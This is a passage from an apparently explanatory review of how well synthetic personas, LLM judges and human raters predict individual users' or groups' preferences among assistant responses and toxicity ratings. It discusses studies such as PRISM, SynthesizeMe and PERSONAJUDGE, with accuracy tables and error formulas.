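- whether the personas and the interaction resemble real users and real use
- whether others can get the code and the full dataset
- comparisons with other methods and across social groups, along with funding, ethics and the authors' own backgrounds

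The reviewers also recommend disclosing which parts of a persona a model wrote. The election results show why this matters, since the life-story personas would do as well as the census-only ones on a demographic check.

### Plausible one at a time

Asking people to look over synthetic personas is a common but weak test of accuracy. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that people may not be able to tell AI-written personas from human-written ones.

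Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this kind of check on a preference dataset in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*. They wanted to train an assistant to offer help without being asked, at times when people would welcome it. They took 1,000 adult personas from NVIDIA's US collection and had GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each. At various points in the week, an assistant proposed something and a simulated user reacted, explained the reaction and described a better response. This produced about 100,000 training examples.

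Five raters then reviewed 600 examples, each with a persona, a situation and a preference. They marked 67.4% usable, 24.9% borderline and 7.7% unusable. The paper's headline figure of 92.3% "at least acceptable" includes the borderline cases. Scores for realism and fit with the profile averaged around 4 out of 5. As with PERSONA's crowdworkers, there was no real user to compare these judgments with. Xuan and colleagues present the check only as evidence of plausibility.

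They also compared the schedules with the 2024 American Time Use Survey, after reweighting its respondents to resemble the personas. Work and productivity made up 24.0% of activities in the schedules, compared with 6.5% in the reweighted survey. Transport made up 8.0% compared with 17.4%, and entertainment 10.0% compared with 17.4%. Xuan and colleagues see this as a shift toward situations where an assistant is useful, and consider the schedules plausible enough for training. That may be fine for their purpose, but a rater who reads one schedule at a time would be unlikely to notice that work's share of activities across the whole population is almost four times too high.

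In a study with 34 real people, participants more often preferred the responses of the trained, personalized assistant. This is good evidence that the training was useful, but it doesn't show that the 1,000 personas had realistic preferences.

### The case for using them anyway

The best argument for synthetic personas is that they can represent users whom a developer would otherwise forget. NVIDIA says that a model asked for 10,000 customer queries with no personas will produce variations on the same handful of people. NVIDIA's own personas include more old and rural people than earlier datasets. If the aim is to find answers that fail someone, a single persona of a retired electrician who can't use an answer is enough to reveal the problem, provided that real retired electricians would have the same trouble. The proportion of retired electricians in the dataset doesn't matter much for this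 purpose.

Balepur and colleagues similarly argue that rejected answers may serve valid but uncommon needs. They trained a model on personas inferred from preference pairs, then had eight people write 144 personas of their own and rate the answers. The raters found that this model tailored answers to their personas better than a model trained without personas. Inferred personas can therefore be useful for training even if nobody has checked how many people they describe.

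Covering a wide range of people with personas is less valuable when the model has little information about them. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, by Prama, Dodds and Danforth, compared eight model-generated personas, such as a Muslim and a supporter of a political party, with real respondents in Bangladesh. The real people did significantly better on culturally specific questions, especially in empathy and credibility.

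Privacy and cost are simpler arguments for using personas written by language models. NVIDIA can release millions of profiles without exposing anyone's personal information, and Xuan and colleagues could train their assistant without recording anyone's week. Additional personas also cost little to produce. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every person alive. In 400 controlled trials, its agents correctly showed or suppressed an assigned behavior 91.5% of the time, so they usually followed their descriptions. This result doesn't show whether the descriptions fit the world's population.

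Some researchers try to keep these advantages while tying personas more closely to real people. *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from Bluesky posts and cautions that they reflect the patterns in those posts. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues aim to create sets of personas that match a real population's diversity and distribution.

A simple way to make the personas better match the real population is to reweight them. If 20% of them support a policy that 40% of the public supports, each supporter can count double (0.4/0.2) and everyone else three-quarters as much (0.6/0.8). This doesn't work if the model wrote no supporters. Reweighting also corrects only what researchers have measured, so weights that correct the level of support for a policy may not correct opinions about how long an answer should be. To fit personas to how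 people rate assistant responses, researchers would need some ratings from real people.

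## Predicting a real user's choice from a profile or from past choices

Some datasets contain a description of a real person and that person's choices. Researchers can show a rater only the description and count how often the rater guesses the choices correctly. Dong and colleagues ran this test in 2024, mainly with data from PRISM, whose participants filled in a profile and then gave first-person ratings of the answers they received in their own conversations.

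The LLM judge saw a participant's question, two responses and nine facts about the participant: age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment, education, marital status and religion. It predicted which response the participant would prefer. Dong and colleagues used about 1,000 pairs from the opening turns of conversations. They left out pairs scored within ten points of each other, because the participant may have had no real preference. They also left out refusals, which people tend to rate low regardless of who they are. Finally, they excluded responses written by the judge model itself, because models may favor their own text.

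### Four datasets, one of them about assistants

Dong and colleagues ran similar tests on three other datasets. A coin would score 50% on each of them.

| Dataset | What the LLM judge had to guess | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which of two assistant responses the user scored higher | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | Which of two answers the person gave to a survey question | 63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversations | Which of two essays about a news article the person wrote | 59.1% |
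| Personal Reddit | Which of two Reddit responses the person wrote | 94.6% |

Personal Reddit is an easy task, which makes the strong result on it less impressive. The dataset exists to test whether models can work out someone's age, location or income from what they write, so its posts are full of clues. One example mentions watching *Twin Peaks* after school, which puts the writer in their late forties. A judge who knows that the user is 47 only has to match the clue to the profile. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be personalization at all, and compare it to checking whether one statement follows from another. Without this dataset, GPT-4's average falls from 72.5% to about 65%.

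Of the remaining three, only PRISM involves choosing between an assistant's responses. OpinionQA and Empathetic Conversations still show how much a profile reveals about a person, but someone's view on gun laws may be easier or harder to predict than which responses they prefer.

### How much of the 73% comes from the profile

A judge can often predict a user's choice without knowing anything about them, because one response is better. If one answer to the tap question is clear and the other recommends painting over the leak, plumbers and tenants will both choose the clear one.

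Dong and colleagues repeated two of the tests with shorter profiles. One version kept education, location and ethnicity, which they considered important, and another kept only religion, which they considered less so. They report the results separately for confident and unconfident judgments. Adding the two groups together gives GPT-4's overall accuracy with each profile:

| What GPT-4 knew about the person | PRISM | OpinionQA |
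|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.5% | 57.5% |
| Religion | 72.7% | 58.8% |
| Education, location and ethnicity | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| Full profile | 72.7% | 63.4% |

On PRISM, GPT-4 was right on 720 of 991 pairs with the full profile and 723 of 995 with religion alone, or about 73% in both cases. Religion may matter for some of PRISM's questions about values, but it is only one part of the profile, so most of the 73% must come from something other than the profile. The likely reason, which Dong and colleagues give, is that in many pairs one response is obviously better whoever the user is.

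The model behind the top row is slightly uncertain. The paper's caption attributes the row to Command R+, a Cohere model, but the full-profile scores printed beside it are identical to GPT-4's. If the row is also GPT-4's, the full profile added about four points on PRISM and six on OpinionQA.

The OpinionQA scores rise steadily as the judge gets more information about the person. Neither survey answer is better for everyone, so the judge must use the profile to score higher than it would by always picking the more popular answer. The full profile also includes political party and ideology, which probably account for part of the final increase, since the survey questions are often political.

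Empathetic Conversations has the lowest accuracy of the three datasets but the largest gain from the profile, from 49.8% to 59.1%. With about 500 judgments, either figure could be off by four points, but the gain is probably real. Ranking the datasets by accuracy would suggest that GPT-4 made the best use of the profile on PRISM, where it gained the least from it. A persona study that reports accuracy without also running the judge with no persona can't show how much the persona helped.

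### Persona sparsity and the best possible score

Dong and colleagues attribute much of the low accuracy to persona sparsity, where a profile contains too little information relevant to the question. Even a long profile can be sparse if, for example, it lists a tenant's marital status, religion and country of birth when the rater needs to know whether she owns a wrench.

Sparsity limits even a perfect rater. Suppose 60 of every 100 people with a certain profile prefer the step-by-step answer. The rater can't tell the 60 from the 40, so the best policy is to choose step-by-step every time and be wrong 40 times. Across all profiles, the highest possible accuracy is

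best accuracy = Σ P(z) × max(p_z, 1 − p_z)

where P(z) is the share of cases with profile z and p_z is the share of those cases in which the user prefers the first answer. If half the cases have a profile with p_z = 0.6 and the other half have one with p_z = 0.9, nobody can score above 75%. Better models don't raise this limit. Better descriptions do, if they separate people who want different things.

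Nobody knows p_z for the profiles in PRISM or OpinionQA, so low accuracy could mean that the profiles contain little useful information, or that GPT-4 failed to use the information in them. One way to investigate is to give the same profiles to people.

### Strangers do about as well as GPT-4

Dong and colleagues recruited 30 Americans through Prolific and gave them 300 items from OpinionQA. Three annotators judged each item, using the same instructions as the models. Their majority answer matched the real respondent on 190 items (63.3%), and GPT-4's answer matched on 187 (62.3%). Individual annotators did slightly worse, at 59.6%.

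This makes sparsity a more plausible explanation, because the profiles contained no obvious clue that the strangers saw and GPT-4 missed. But both may have misread the profiles in the same way.

If both survey answers are about equally common, matching a real respondent 63% of the time is a kappa of about 0.27. Role-players agreed with each other much more, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 between GPT-4 and the crowdworkers who played PERSONA's invented users, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

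Dong and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are comparable to third-person human raters. That is a fair reading, and it is useful to someone who would otherwise hire such raters, but it means that both are weak ways to find out what users want.

### Keeping only the confident judgments

If a judge flagged cases where the profile was too sparse for the question, researchers could discard them. Dong and colleagues asked each model to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, with 81 to 100 reserved for cases where the profile gave "direct and explicit evidence". They then compared accuracy on either side of a threshold of 80.

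For GPT-4, the threshold worked well on two datasets. On PRISM, GPT-4 was right on 108 of 120 high-certainty pairs (90%), compared with 70% of the rest. On OpinionQA, it was right on 385 of 480 high-certainty items (80%), compared with 60% of the rest. But only 12% of the PRISM pairs and 16% of the OpinionQA items met the threshold, as did only 4 of 506 on Empathetic Conversations.

Other models used the scale differently. GPT-3.5 put nearly all of its OpinionQA judgments above the threshold and was no more accurate on them than on the few below it. Command R+ put only two out of 3,015 above it. The problem can also occur with later models. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges imitate the scores that experts gave to product ideas. They used the same threshold of 80, which removed at most 0.32% of predictions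 in any category. Anyone who uses a certainty threshold needs to set it for their particular model and check it against some first-person ratings.

A model's high certainty may not come from the user's profile. When GPT-4 was given only the PRISM participants' religion, it still reported high certainty on 92 pairs and was right on 81 of them (88%). Religion can hardly have provided direct and explicit evidence for so many choices, so GPT-4 was probably recognizing pairs in which one response was better for everyone. Selecting such pairs with a certainty threshold raises accuracy but removes the cases that personalization is for. On OpinionQA, by contrast, GPT-4's certainty did depend on the profile, as the number of high-certainty judgments fell from 480 with the full profile to 10 with religion alone.

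Dong and colleagues also report that GPT-4 beats people on high-certainty items, with 79% correct (38 of 48) against 71% for the human majority (30 of 42). The two sets of items may not be the same, and with so few items, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Even when the threshold works, the remaining items are a skewed sample. A company that compares two assistants using only confident judgments is likely to keep strongly partisan users with political questions and lose moderate users with questions about cover letters. Its result may then be fairly accurate, but only for a small and unusual part of its traffic.

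### Newer models and closer calls

The models in Dong and colleagues' study date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might get more out of a profile. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating the study in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They used the same prompt on a filtered version of PRISM. They kept users with at least five preference pairs. To remove easy pairs, they had GPT-4o-mini select questions on which tastes might differ, and kept only pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed. This left 16,705 pairs from about 720 users, and they tested on roughly half of them.

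Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.4% of the time with no information about the user and 53.9% of the time with the demographic profile. Each figure is uncertain by about 1.2 points, so the profile made no detectable difference. The scores are low partly because the filter selected pairs that are hard for LLM judges, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 73%. But they support the suspicion that pairs with an obvious winner raised GPT-4's score, because accuracy was close to chance once such pairs were removed.

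The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, was an exception, rising from 51.7% to 55.0% with demographics. None of Ryan and colleagues' own prompts did as well for that model. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 52.8% to 54.1%. It's odd that demographics helped the weakest model most, and a gain that shrinks as models grow is not very encouraging for using demographics with current models.

Ryan and colleagues also tested models from 2025, but not with demographic profiles. Without any information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.5% on the PRISM pairs and Qwen3-32B scored 56.2%, only about two points above Llama 3.3 70B. Greater general ability didn't help these models much in predicting what a stranger would like. It is still unknown whether a model from 2026 can extract more from a profile, but the sparsity limit would apply to it too.

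Ryan and colleagues also trained a reward model on thousands of ratings from PRISM without identifying the raters. It predicted users' choices correctly 63.5% of the time, well above every prompted judge. So even on these hard pairs, PRISM's users had common preferences, and the LLM judges missed these as well as personal tastes. A developer with many ratings from its own users would probably gain more by learning what those users generally like than by adding a profile to a judge's prompt.

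### Showing the judge what the person chose before

The main alternative to describing a person is to show the judge some of their earlier choices. If a tenant picked the longer answer to questions about a blocked drain and a tripped fuse, a judge can guess, without knowing her age, that she will also want the longer answer to a question about a tap.

Ryan and colleagues' method, SynthesizeMe, uses a user's past choices in three steps. A model first guesses why the user preferred one response to another, and the method keeps the explanations that lead to correct predictions on other choices by the same user. The model then writes a short persona from these explanations. Finally, the method searches for the past choices that work best as examples. The judge can then receive the persona, the examples or both.

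For Llama 3.3 70B on PRISM, examples alone raised accuracy from 54.4% to 57.8%. The written persona alone gave 53.8%, no better than using neither, and adding it to the examples gave 57.0%. The personas were based on the user's real behavior, but turning several choices into a paragraph seems to have lost what was useful in them, at least for this model. Smaller models did benefit somewhat from personas they wrote using instructions that the large model had helped to optimize.

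Ryan and colleagues also compared the personas with PRISM participants' sign-up statements about what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged that 56% of the personas written by the 70B model strongly matched the right participant's statement, and that 46% to 47% matched a random participant's statement. Many of the personas were therefore vague enough to fit almost anyone.

The gains were larger on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models on questions of their own. Examples raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0%, and each additional past choice added about 0.8 points. PRISM's participants had only five or six conversations each, so several of their choices often concerned one topic, while Arena users may have asked about 15 different things. But with only 131 Arena users, the margins of error are around four points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy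 fell slightly with personal information, from 68.1% to 66.4%. Ryan and colleagues suggest that its developer may have trained it on the public Arena data, which would have made its guesses without personal information unusually good.

### PERSONAJUDGE: choices, reasons and mouse clicks

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, collected much richer records from fewer people. Their 32 raters were professional annotators who compared responses in conversations from a public Anthropic dataset. One task was to choose the more helpful response and the other the more harmless one, with "neutral" also allowed. Each task had 21 raters who made 100 judgments each, for a total of 4,200 across both tasks. The study predicts raters' judgments of other people's conversations, not users' judgments of their own.

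Besides the raters' choices, the researchers recorded their mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and pauses. The raters then watched a replay of their session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, what they thought of each response and why they chose as they did.

For each rater, He and colleagues set aside 40 judgments as a source of examples and tested predictions on the other 60. The LLM judge worked in two steps:

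1. It saw examples of this rater being neutral and having a preference, and guessed whether the rater would have a preference about the new pair.
2. If so, it saw examples of the rater preferring the first or second response, and guessed which one the rater would choose.

Splitting the task this way forces the judge to consider a neutral answer, which LLM judges otherwise neglect. Dong and colleagues had already noticed that models rarely call a tie when they can. In He and colleagues' study, raters answered "neutral" 44% of the time on harmlessness and 31% on helpfulness, while judges given no examples did so at most 4% of the time, even with the two steps. A judge that never answers "neutral" can't score above 56% on the harmlessness task, even if it predicts all the rater's other answers correctly.

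He and colleagues tested 64 configurations, combining four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier) with one, two, four or eight examples and four combinations of records. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the spoken explanations did best on harmlessness, matching raters on 58.1% of items, 9.9 points more than the same model without personal data. On helpfulness it reached 55.8%, a gain of 5.8 points. With three possible answers, random guessing would score 33%.

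Averaged across all 64 configurations, personal data raised accuracy only from 45.2% to 48.0% on harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% on helpfulness. After He and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, three of the 64 gains on harmlessness were statistically significant, and none of the gains on helpfulness were.

The type of record mattered more than the choice of model:

| Records in the examples | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
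|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Choices and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Choices and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Explanations helped, probably because a comment such as "both refuse, but this one offers a phone number" gives a language model a criterion it can apply to the next pair. A log of cursor positions over time is only loosely related to what the rater cared about. He and colleagues gave the judge raw sequences of events, and note that summaries, such as how often someone reread a response, might work better.

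The useful record, raters' explanations of their judgments, takes much longer to collect than the logs. A judgment took just under a minute, and the software logged it without taking any more of the rater's time, but explaining it took another four and a half to five minutes. At that rate, one person would need about four hours to produce 40 explained judgments. Accuracy hardly improved beyond four examples, so a smaller collection might be enough, but someone would still have to talk through their choices.

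### Did the judge learn about the person?

He and colleagues found that a judge predicted a rater's choices better from that rater's own examples than from other raters' examples. The scores were 47.7% versus 45.0% on harmlessness and 51.5% versus 47.1% on helpfulness. These differences are modest, but they are good evidence that the judge picked up something specific to the person and didn't just learn what the task looks like.

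Hirota and colleagues found much the same with a different task and newer models. Their experts scored about 300 patent-based product ideas on qualities such as novelty and market size. One expert gave a scheme for customizing electronic medical records a 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. A judge shown this expert's earlier scores also gave it a 2, while a judge shown other experts' scores gave it a 4. Across several sizes of the Qwen3 model, judges usually predicted an expert's scores better when shown that expert's own earlier scores than when shown other experts' scores. With GPT-5 mini, the expert's own scores clearly improved predictions of market size and of whether a business need existed, made no difference for innovativeness, and made predictions of competitive advantage worse.

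A judge partly learns how strict a person is in this way. That helps it predict the person's scores, but helps little in predicting which of two responses the person would pick, since a strict expert and a lenient one may rank ideas in the same order.

He and colleagues also compared their judge with a simple rule that needs no language model and always predicts each rater's most common answer. For a rater who is usually neutral, the rule always predicts "neutral". Averaged over the 64 configurations, the judge was 1.9 points worse than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant. The recommended Claude configuration looks better, with scores of 58% on harmlessness and 56% on helpfulness, while the reported differences imply that the rule scored about 50% and 47%. But the significance test covers only the average, and picking the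 best of 64 configurations inflates its score.

The choice of examples may have put the judge at a disadvantage. Where possible, He and colleagues showed it equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral judgments, so the examples didn't reveal how often a rater is neutral, which is the information the rule depends on. Telling the judge "this rater answers neutral 70% of the time" would be easy and might combine the strengths of the judge and the rule.

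He and colleagues also looked at the roughly one-fifth of cases in which a rater disagreed with the majority of the three people who judged the item. The judge predicted the rater's answer in about 36% of these cases. The researchers stress that predicting the majority's answer would always be wrong here, but that is true by definition. A random guess among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so the comparison between a rater's own examples and other people's is stronger evidence of personalization.

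Average prediction accuracy for individual raters ranged from 39% to 66% on helpfulness. Raters who often answered "neutral" were the hardest to predict on that task (the correlation between neutrality and accuracy was −0.89), but the link was weak on harmlessness (−0.27). Raters who often disagreed with the majority were also harder to predict on both tasks. Simulated ratings therefore represent people with firm, conventional preferences better than people with mixed or unusual ones, even though unusual users are a large part of the reason to personalize.

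We don't know how close these scores are to the best possible, because He and colleagues didn't ask raters to judge the same items twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people picked the same side again only 68% of the time. If He and colleagues' raters are as inconsistent, part of the remaining error comes from that inconsistency.

### Demographics as a name tag

LLM judges may do badly with demographic profiles because nobody has trained them to use demographics. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Demographics* (2025) by training Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. The ratings covered the intimacy and sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, and the safety of chatbot conversations. The model learned to predict how a particular person had rated a particular text.

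The researchers trained one version of the model on the text alone. Other versions also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both. A model trained on dozens of ratings with the same ID can learn how that person tends to rate.

When Orlikowski and colleagues tested the model on new texts rated by the same people, demographics improved its predictions a little and rater IDs improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID gave no further benefit. When they tested it on people it had never seen, for whom an ID can't help, demographics made almost no difference. A real link between, say, age and perceived politeness should have improved those predictions.

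Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that demographics helped with familiar people because the attributes identified individual raters. If only one rater in the data is a 62-year-old Black man with a doctorate, those four facts identify him as surely as an ID does, and the model can learn his habits without learning anything about older Black men with doctorates. To check, they separated raters with a unique combination of attributes from raters who shared a common one. The large gains were all among the unique raters, with no consistent improvement for people with common profiles.

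If researchers evaluating persona-based judges split their data by question, so that the same people appear in training and testing, a model that has memorized individuals can seem to have learned how demographics relate to choices. Splitting the data by person prevents this.

All the raters in the study were American, the profiles had only four attributes, and most of the texts weren't assistant responses. But the safety ratings, which were of chatbot conversations, followed the same pattern as the other four tasks. Orlikowski and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions and IDs made them worse, so the result may depend on the data and the type of model.

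Models trained with individuals' IDs also came closer to the real spread of ratings on texts that people disagreed about. Individual histories preserve differences within a group that a demographic label tends to hide.

New users have no past choices to predict from yet, and synthetic personas never will unless a language model invents some. For such users, a profile may be the only information available, and it adds little when predicting one person's choice. Predicting the average response of a thousand people with that profile is easier, because their individual quirks partly cancel out.

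## People and models estimating how a group would rate

To estimate a group's average rating, a rater needs some idea of what its members think. Researchers have tested such estimates mostly on offensive comments, because groups often disagree about what is offensive and their members are easy to ask directly.

### Guessing what the other party finds offensive

For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) collected 2,310 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They had 20 Americans rate each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents. They set these quotas because 66% of the raters in a pilot were Democrats. Each rater said how offensive they found the comment, then how offensive they thought members of the other two groups would find it. One comment said that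 Donald Trump and everyone associated with the "insurrection" belonged in prison. Republicans found it offensive and expected independents to agree, but independents didn't.

The researchers took the majority view in each group and used Cohen's kappa to compare predictions with the target group's own ratings. They also compared the groups' own ratings with each other, which gives the score that predictors would have got by simply repeating their own opinion:

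| Who predicted for whom | General: prediction | General: own opinion | Abortion: prediction | Abortion: own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans for Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Independents for Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Democrats for Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Independents for Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Democrats for independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
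| Republicans for independents | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

On general political comments, predictions matched the other group's ratings hardly better than the predictors' own opinions did, and in two cases slightly worse. On comments about abortion, all six sets of predictions did worse than the predictors' own opinions. Independents' own ratings matched Republicans' with a kappa of 0.36, but their predictions for Republicans reached only 0.15, so they seem to have overestimated how much Republicans differed from them. On comments about guns, all the kappas were close to zero.

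In some cases, outsiders agreed with each other more than with the group they were judging. On general comments, Democrats and independents agreed about what would offend Republicans with a kappa of 0.49, but neither group matched Republicans' own ratings that well. On abortion, Republicans and independents agreed about what would offend Democrats with a kappa of 0.57, but their predictions were no better than chance. Agreement between guessers is poor evidence of accuracy here, as it was in PERSONA's human check.

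*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya et al., 2024) reanalyzed the ratings with other measures of agreement. Weerasooriya and colleagues had called Republicans the worst predictors, but in the new analysis Democrats were the worst and independents the best. The ranking seems to depend on the measure and on which comments are included, so it is a weak basis for deciding which raters to hire.

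In Pandita and colleagues' results, independents predicted party members' ratings at least as well as members' own ratings matched one another, though neither was a good guide to how a given member would rate. On a chance-corrected score where 1 is perfect agreement, Democrats agreed with one another at 0.18, and independents' predictions for Democrats matched Democrats' own ratings equally well. For Republicans, the figures were 0.14 among members and 0.16 for independents' predictions.

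This gives some support to Pandita and colleagues' suggestion that independents could stand in for the other groups when money is short. They also warn that a pool of outsiders would miss insults coded so that only the people they target will notice them.

### Imagining another person's point of view

Raters might predict better if they tried harder to see things from the other person's side. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, tested this idea in 25 experiments. They first described some of the tasks to 336 people, and about two-thirds expected participants to be more accurate if told to take the other person's perspective.

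In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers, for example by naming the emotion in a photograph or deciding whether a smile was fake or a speaker was lying. Some received no special instruction, while others had to put themselves in the person's shoes "as if you were that person". Those given this instruction reported trying harder to do so, but they were less accurate by an average of 0.26 standard deviations. Few individual experiments showed a significant drop in accuracy, and repeating the same test sometimes reversed the result. It is therefore safer to conclude that the instruction didn't help than that it made people less accurate.

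Eyal and colleagues also had participants predict the preferences and attitudes of people they knew, including their spouses, and again found no consistent benefit from taking the other person's perspective. Doing so made participants rely less on their own perspective, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. The researchers cite an earlier study in which married people would have predicted their partner's preferences better by assuming that their partner agreed with them. Independents would likewise have predicted Republicans' views on abortion better by assuming that Republicans agreed with them.

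In the final experiment, participants became more accurate when they could talk to the other person, but not when they only imagined the person's perspective. None of the experiments involved an assistant's answers, and the participants judged individuals rather than groups. Still, the results suggest that giving a rater facts about the user, such as that the tenant doesn't own a wrench, will be more useful than telling the rater to "put yourself in the tenant's shoes."

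*Labeling in Their Shoes* (2025) reports more encouraging results from priming crowdworkers to feel empathy before they label text. The workers' labels agreed with expert consensus about 10% to 20% more than labels from standard crowdsourcing. But the comparison is with experts, so it doesn't show whether the workers came closer to the views of the people they empathized with.

### What percentage would call it toxic?

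Weerasooriya and colleagues asked for a single answer on behalf of all Republicans, although Republicans disagree with one another. In *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) instead asked people what percentage of women or men would call a comment toxic. In this research, a toxic comment is one rude or hateful enough that a reader might leave the discussion. The answer is a perspective-taking estimate, which researchers can check by asking enough women or men whether they would call the comment toxic.

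Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, used the same data to compare people's estimates with those of language models. They define the target as the group mean:

f*(x, g) = E[ Y(x) ]

Here x is the comment, g is the group, and Y(x) is one member's judgment (1 for "toxic", 0 for "not toxic"). E is the average over all members of the group. If 60% of women would call a comment toxic, f* is 0.6.

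For a yes-or-no question like this, the group mean also gives the distribution, because the other 40% must have said no. On a five-point scale, the mean doesn't determine the distribution, as the example of the plumbers and tenants shows.

### Bias, correlated errors and variance

Amin and colleagues measure accuracy by mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between an estimate and the group mean. An estimate that always misses by 25 percentage points has an error of 0.25², or 0.0625. If researchers average the answers of k raters, the error is

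error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

The first term is the square of the bias, μ, which is the average difference between the raters' answers and the truth. If raters guess 10 points too low on average, μ is −0.10 and μ² is 0.01. Asking more raters of the same kind doesn't reduce this term.

V is the variance of the raters' answers around their own average, and γ is the correlation between two raters' errors on the same comment. If all the raters have read the same news stories about what offends women, they may all overestimate the reaction to one comment and underestimate it for another. Averaging the answers doesn't cancel these shared errors, so an error of γV also remains however many raters the researchers ask.

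The last term is the part of the variance that comes from raters' separate errors. It is proportional to 1/k, so it is a quarter as large with four raters as with one, and a hundredth as large with 100.

The formula also applies to group members who say whether they themselves find the comment toxic. A random sample of members has no bias, and their labels are independent, so μ and γ are both zero. But each label is either 0 or 1, so if 60% of the group would call the comment toxic, the variance of one label is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the error of k labels is 0.24/k.

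We can compare these labels with two hypothetical sources of estimates. One is a crowd of people who guess 10 points too low on average, with a variance of 0.04 and an error correlation of 0.3. The other is a model that is always 25 points off and gives the same answer every time.

| Number of answers averaged | Members' own labels | People's estimates | Model's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.0625 |
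| 4 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0625 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.0625 |

A single estimate from the model is about as good as four members' labels, even though the model is badly biased, because one member can only answer 0 or 1, and both are far from 0.6. But fifty members' labels have about a thirteenth of the model's error, and asking the model fifty times doesn't reduce its error.

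Duan and colleagues found this trade-off among people. When outsiders' estimates cost the same as members' own labels, the estimates were often less accurate because they were more biased, although they had less variance. Outsiders' estimates were a better use of money when members were expensive to recruit and the budget was small. Asking outsiders about women and men together improved their estimates.

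### One model estimate against several members

Duan and colleagues chose 120 comments from social networks. Half were hostile to women and half to men, and a classifier had scored equal numbers as low, medium and high in toxicity. Women and men rated the comments on a five-point scale from "very healthy" to "very toxic", and each group's mean was the share of its raters who chose one of the two toxic levels. On average, about 55 women and 54 men rated each comment. Amin and colleagues added non-binary raters but could recruit only about 15 per comment.

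The people who made the estimates had not given any of the members' ratings, and neither they nor the models saw those ratings. The models received much the same instructions as the people, including definitions of toxicity, and gave a percentage.

For all three groups, a single estimate from any of the main GPT models was more accurate than a single person's estimate. Most of the advantage came from lower variance, but the models were also less biased. People tended to underestimate how many group members would call a comment toxic, while some models overestimated the number.

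A single model estimate was also about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. By the formula, the average of 50 women's labels would have a tenth of the model's error or less, so "superior annotators" in the paper's subtitle applies only when the budget covers just a few women's labels.

Averaging several people's estimates helped at first, but the benefit then leveled off, which Amin and colleagues see as a sign of correlated errors. Their method probably exaggerates the leveling off. They simulated crowds of up to ten people by drawing repeatedly from the estimates they had, which averaged about eight per comment for women and men and 3.5 for non-binary people. Repeated draws from so few estimates can't show how much additional people would help.

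The choice of model could also change whether the model or people did better, and some mid-sized models beat larger ones from other developers. Combining large models from different developers gave modest gains, but the combination was often worse than the best single model.

### Larger errors about other groups

People made larger errors about the other gender than about their own, especially when women estimated men's reactions. Amin and colleagues' explanation is that two biases can reinforce each other. A man estimating women's reactions may know few of the women who would mind a comment most, so he pictures the wrong mix of women. He may also judge how each of them would react by his own, more tolerant standard. If these biases are a and b, the squared bias is

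(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

If each bias lowers his estimate by 10 points, the total is 0.04. Without the 2ab term, it would be 0.02. If the biases had opposite signs, they would cancel.

A language model can also represent the wrong mix of people, because of gaps in its training text, or misjudge their reactions, because later training made it cautious. Amin and colleagues argue that these two biases have separate causes and so are less likely to reinforce each other. The model they tested was about equally accurate for women and men, which fits this explanation. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody can measure the two biases separately.

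Developers first train a model on large amounts of text and then train it further to follow instructions. For the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the second stage cut the variance from about 0.033 to 0.001 but raised the average bias from about 1 point to 10. The model's answers became more consistent, but asking it again can't remove the added bias.

### When reasoning makes an estimate worse

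Letting a model reason before it answered often made its estimates less accurate. Amin and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found that the models tended to start by estimating what share of the group would call the comment toxic, but end up deciding whether it met the definition of toxicity.

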